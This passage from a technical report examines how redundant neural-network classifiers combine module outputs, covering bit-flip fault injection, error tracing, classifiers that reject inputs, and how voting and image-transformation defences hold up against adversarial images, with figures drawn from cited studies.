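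The designer can collect ties faster by testing difficult inputs, but then has to measure the tie rate on a representative sample. Multiplying the tie rate by the upper bound on the rule's error rate on ties gives a bound on the errors that ties add to the whole system. If 46 of 10,000 inputs are ties and the rule resolves them all correctly, this bound is 0.46% × 6.5%, or 0.03% of all inputs. If a broken module raised the tie rate to 50%, the bound would rise to 3.3%. The 3.3% figure assumes that the rule is as accurate on ties caused by a fault as on natural ones, which is unlikely if it follows the most confident module.

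### Injecting hardware faults

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting a computation to see how the system responds. A software test of a combining rule can use this method.

1. Run all the modules without a fault and store their outputs.
2. In one module, choose a layer, an operation or stored parameter in that layer, and a bit. Flip the bit and run the module again on the same input.
3. Merge the corrupted output with the other modules' stored outputs under each rule.
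4. Count how often the final output changes, and separate changes from right to wrong from changes to an abstention.
5. Repeat with the same fault in all the modules, to imitate a defect in a chip or memory that they share.

Only the corrupted module has to run again in step 2. If the other two modules agree but the fault still changes the three-way majority vote, the voter has a bug.

The test should cover both temporary and lasting faults. A flipped bit in an intermediate result affects one run, while a flipped bit in a stored parameter affects every input until the system reloads the parameter. Some systems correct parameters before using them. For example, *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* describes keeping three copies of critical parameters and taking a majority vote on their values. This vote corrects a flip in one copy before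 it can affect a prediction, so the designer also has to inject faults after the vote to test the combining rule.

A test that corrupts only a model's 8-bit parameters would miss faults in its 32-bit accumulators, which hold running sums. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) found that the 32-bit parts of two image classifiers, including the accumulators, were more sensitive to faults than the 8-bit parts. An accumulator's top bits represent values far larger than the sums it normally holds. In an example from *Exploration of Fault Tolerance for AI Workloads* (2025), one flipped bit changes a sum of 64 to 65,600.

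Trying every possible fault soon becomes impractical. *TreeFI* tests fewer faults by grouping each layer's values into ranges where flipping a given bit has a similar numerical effect. It injects more faults into ranges that are common or hard to predict, then weights each range's result by how often its values occur. Suppose 90% of values lie in a range where the flip changes 1% of predictions, and 10% lie in a range where it changes 40%. The weighted rate is 4.9%, whereas a plain average of the two ranges would give 20.5%.

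| Faults in the intermediate results of a small image classifier | Injections | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every fault | 9,437,184 | |
| Earlier sampling method | 740,354 | 7 h 13 min |
| TreeFI | 34,934 | 28 min |

Both sampling methods aimed for a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence. That may be too wide for a safety-critical system, since a measured rate of 0.2% could mean a true rate of 1.2%. In ordinary random sampling, a margin ten times narrower takes about a hundred times as many injections. TreeFI counts any change of label in a single network as a failure, even a change from wrong to right, so its failure rate is not the accepted error rate of a redundant system.

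Software injection shows what happens after a particular fault, but not how often that fault occurs. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) warns that fault rates from programmable chips do not apply directly to finished accelerator chips, because the ways of causing faults differ. A designer should therefore use software tests to compare combining rules and hardware tests to estimate how often the system will fail.

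The designer can simulate some failures by editing the stored records instead of injecting faults inside the network. The edited records can make one module always output the same class with full confidence, repeat its previous output, return NaN or return nothing. The designer should repeat the test with each module as the faulty one, because the order in which the code compares modules can affect the result.

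### Tracing a wrong output to its cause

The records also help to explain errors. Replaying a wrong output without each module in turn often identifies the cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Most modules are right, but the average is wrong | One module has pulled the average | The output becomes right without that module |
| Two or more modules choose the same wrong class | A shared error has decided the vote | Run them again on healthy hardware |
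| Ties become frequent and the same module wins most of them | The tie-breaking rule follows a faulty module | Compare the modules' accuracy within ties |
| The output changes when the modules change places in the list | The code treats NaN or equal scores differently by position | Inspect the scores on those inputs |

The first symptom doesn't prove that averaging is the worse rule, because a single module can also pull an average from wrong to right. The designer should count both cases. For the second symptom, an error that persists on healthy hardware comes from the models or the input, while an error that disappears suggests a temporary fault or a defect in something the modules share.

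Only some of these symptoms are visible once the system is in use. Frequent ties can be detected without labelled data, but without labels a unanimous wrong answer looks the same as a right one. A system should therefore keep its records so that someone can label a sample later.

### Comparing classifiers that may reject an input

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, describe nine designs that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Five use one main classifier, with a built-in self-check, a timer, a check on the input, a check on the output, or checks on both. The other four combine several classifiers:

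- Recovery blocks try one classifier after another until one is confident enough.
- Plain voting requires a set number of classifiers to agree.
- Weighted voting gives more influence to those that are rarely wrong.
- Stacking trains another classifier to merge the outputs.

The researchers tested seven of these, leaving out the self-check and the timer. They used three tabular datasets (network attacks, computer errors and metro train faults) and three image datasets (facial expressions, flowers and food). They imitated unfamiliar inputs by leaving some kinds of attack and fault out of the training data and altering some test images.

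Rejection worked far better on the metro data than on the network data. On the metro data, a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) misclassified 12.6% of inputs. Adding an input check cut accepted errors to almost zero by rejecting 12.6% of inputs, nearly all of which the forest would have misclassified. On the network data, checks on the input and output cut errors from 12.3% to 2.5% but rejected 22.3% of inputs, more than half of which the forest would have classified correctly.

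Plain voting left the fewest accepted errors overall. The next table shows how much of the unfamiliar data each design rejected.

| | Network | Computer | Metro | Faces | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, input check | 83% | 82% | 100% | 99% | 83% | 86% |
| One classifier, confidence threshold | 0% | 4% | 0% | 90% | 32% | 26% |
| Plain voting | 83% | 82% | 100% | 90% | 37% | 25% |
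| Weighted voting | 78% | 49% | 98% | 100% | 80% | 86% |
| Stacking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 22% | 20% |

On the tabular data, plain voting rejected the same share of unfamiliar inputs as one classifier with an input check. On the images, it did about as well as one network with a confidence threshold. So voting itself did little to help reject unfamiliar inputs, and some of the voting models already had these checks.

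A method with a low rejection rate can still be accurate, however. Stacking rejected none of the unfamiliar metro data, yet was almost perfectly accurate on the metro test as a whole. The task had only two classes, normal and abnormal, and the final classifier learned that inputs the other classifiers rejected were usually abnormal. This doesn't work with many classes, and stacking performed poorly on the images.

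The number of votes required also affects the error rate. In the image vote, the three pairs of members were wrong together on 6%, 5% and 4% of images. If members that were wrong together chose the same class, the earlier formula implies that a two-out-of-three vote would err on at least 7% of images. Requiring all three to agree would limit errors to at most 4%, but would reject more images. A designer who copies this system should replay the records with both thresholds.

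### Attacks on the input or on one module

If an altered image fools only one of three networks, the other two can outvote that network. But an attacker who knows all three networks can search for one alteration that makes them all choose the same wrong class. No combining rule can correct an error that all three share. Such errors can be more frequent under attack than on ordinary inputs, because the attacker chooses the inputs.

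An attacker who controls only one module's scores gains most from rules that use confidence, because the attacker can decide the result for almost every input by reporting full confidence or an extreme logit. In a majority vote of three, the attacker decides the result only when the other two modules disagree.

Testing only one kind of attack can favour the wrong rule. Dhasade and colleagues compared several rules on the 100-class task with 17 models, four of them corrupted. The last column gives results for trimming combined with a small neural network that they trained to merge outputs despite corruption.

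| Attack | Average | Median | Trimmed average | Trained combiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed and doubled logits | 78.8% | 65.8% | 74.8% | 78.0% |
| Support for the runner-up class, knowing the rule | 56.0% | 62.9% | 60.8% | 63.7% |
| Scores optimised against the rule | 39.2% | 41.7% | 44.9% | 49.6% |

A different one of the three simple rules did best under each attack. The trained combiner was best or nearly best throughout, but it needs training data and loses a little accuracy when no model is corrupted. The test closest to one bad module in three had three corrupted models out of ten, and its models were trained on less similar data. Under the strongest attack, the trained combiner was right on 33.2% of inputs and the trimmed average on 24.0%, so neither would be safe without abstention.

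### Image transformations as a defence

Many manipulated images no longer fool a model if the system first shifts, blurs or otherwise transforms them. Researchers have tried to use such transformations as a defence, but attackers can allow for them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined five of these defences, the strongest of which had kept accuracy above 60% in its developers' tests. A new attack reduced that accuracy to 0%. The paper notes that a group of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member.

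*Detecting Adversarial Examples by Input Transformations, Defense Perturbations, and Voting* (2021) tested a redundant system of three networks on images made to fool all three at once. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each network, the system compared the probabilities for an image with those for a transformed copy, and took a large difference as a sign of manipulation. It flagged the image if at least two networks showed such a difference, so the vote decided whether the image was suspicious, not which class it showed.

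This worked very well on ordinary manipulated images, but not on those designed to survive transformations. Adding random noise worked best of the tested transformations against these, with an AUROC of about 0.82, but catching every manipulated image meant flagging about half of the normal ones. Some transformations did worse than chance. Images designed to survive shifting, blurring and noise also tended to survive other transformations.

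The researchers then added a fixed pattern of pixels, called a defense perturbation, to each image before the comparison. They trained the pattern to make the surviving images sensitive to transformations again. Detection improved greatly, even against an attacker who had built a similar pattern from different images. Voting improved detection over a single network in most cases, but not for rotation, where the networks' performance varied widely. The defense depends on keeping the pattern and its training data secret, and the experiment doesn't show that it would still work if either leaked.

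*A Perturbation Resistant Transformation and Classification System for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses transformed copies of an image to correct the prediction instead of only flagging the image. It counts only the copies whose label differs from the original, and if the most common new label reaches a threshold, that label replaces the original. With ten copies and a threshold of four, four copies that agree on a new label could change the prediction even if the other six keep the original label. This makes sense if the original label is suspect, but it can also replace a correct label with a wrong one, so the threshold needs testing on normal images.

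Transforming an input can help an attacker. *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes images manipulated so that the attack works only after a particular transformation. Tests of a system that gives each module a differently transformed copy should therefore include attacks aimed at those copies as well as at the original.

The Barcelona group, whose modules receive such copies, has also studied attacks. The European Union's CORDIS record of the project, *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, lists a 2025 conference paper by Caro, Brando and Abella, *Leveraging image-based transformations to mitigate adversarial attacks in AI-based safety-critical systems*. Given the earlier failures, the most important test of any such defence is against an attacker who knows which transformations it uses.

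*Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) warns that tests limited to particular kinds of image alteration underestimate attackers who change or combine their methods. A security team should therefore try several attacks on the complete system, including its combining rule and fallback. The designer should then compare combining rules by their worst result across these attacks, because an attacker will choose the method that works best.
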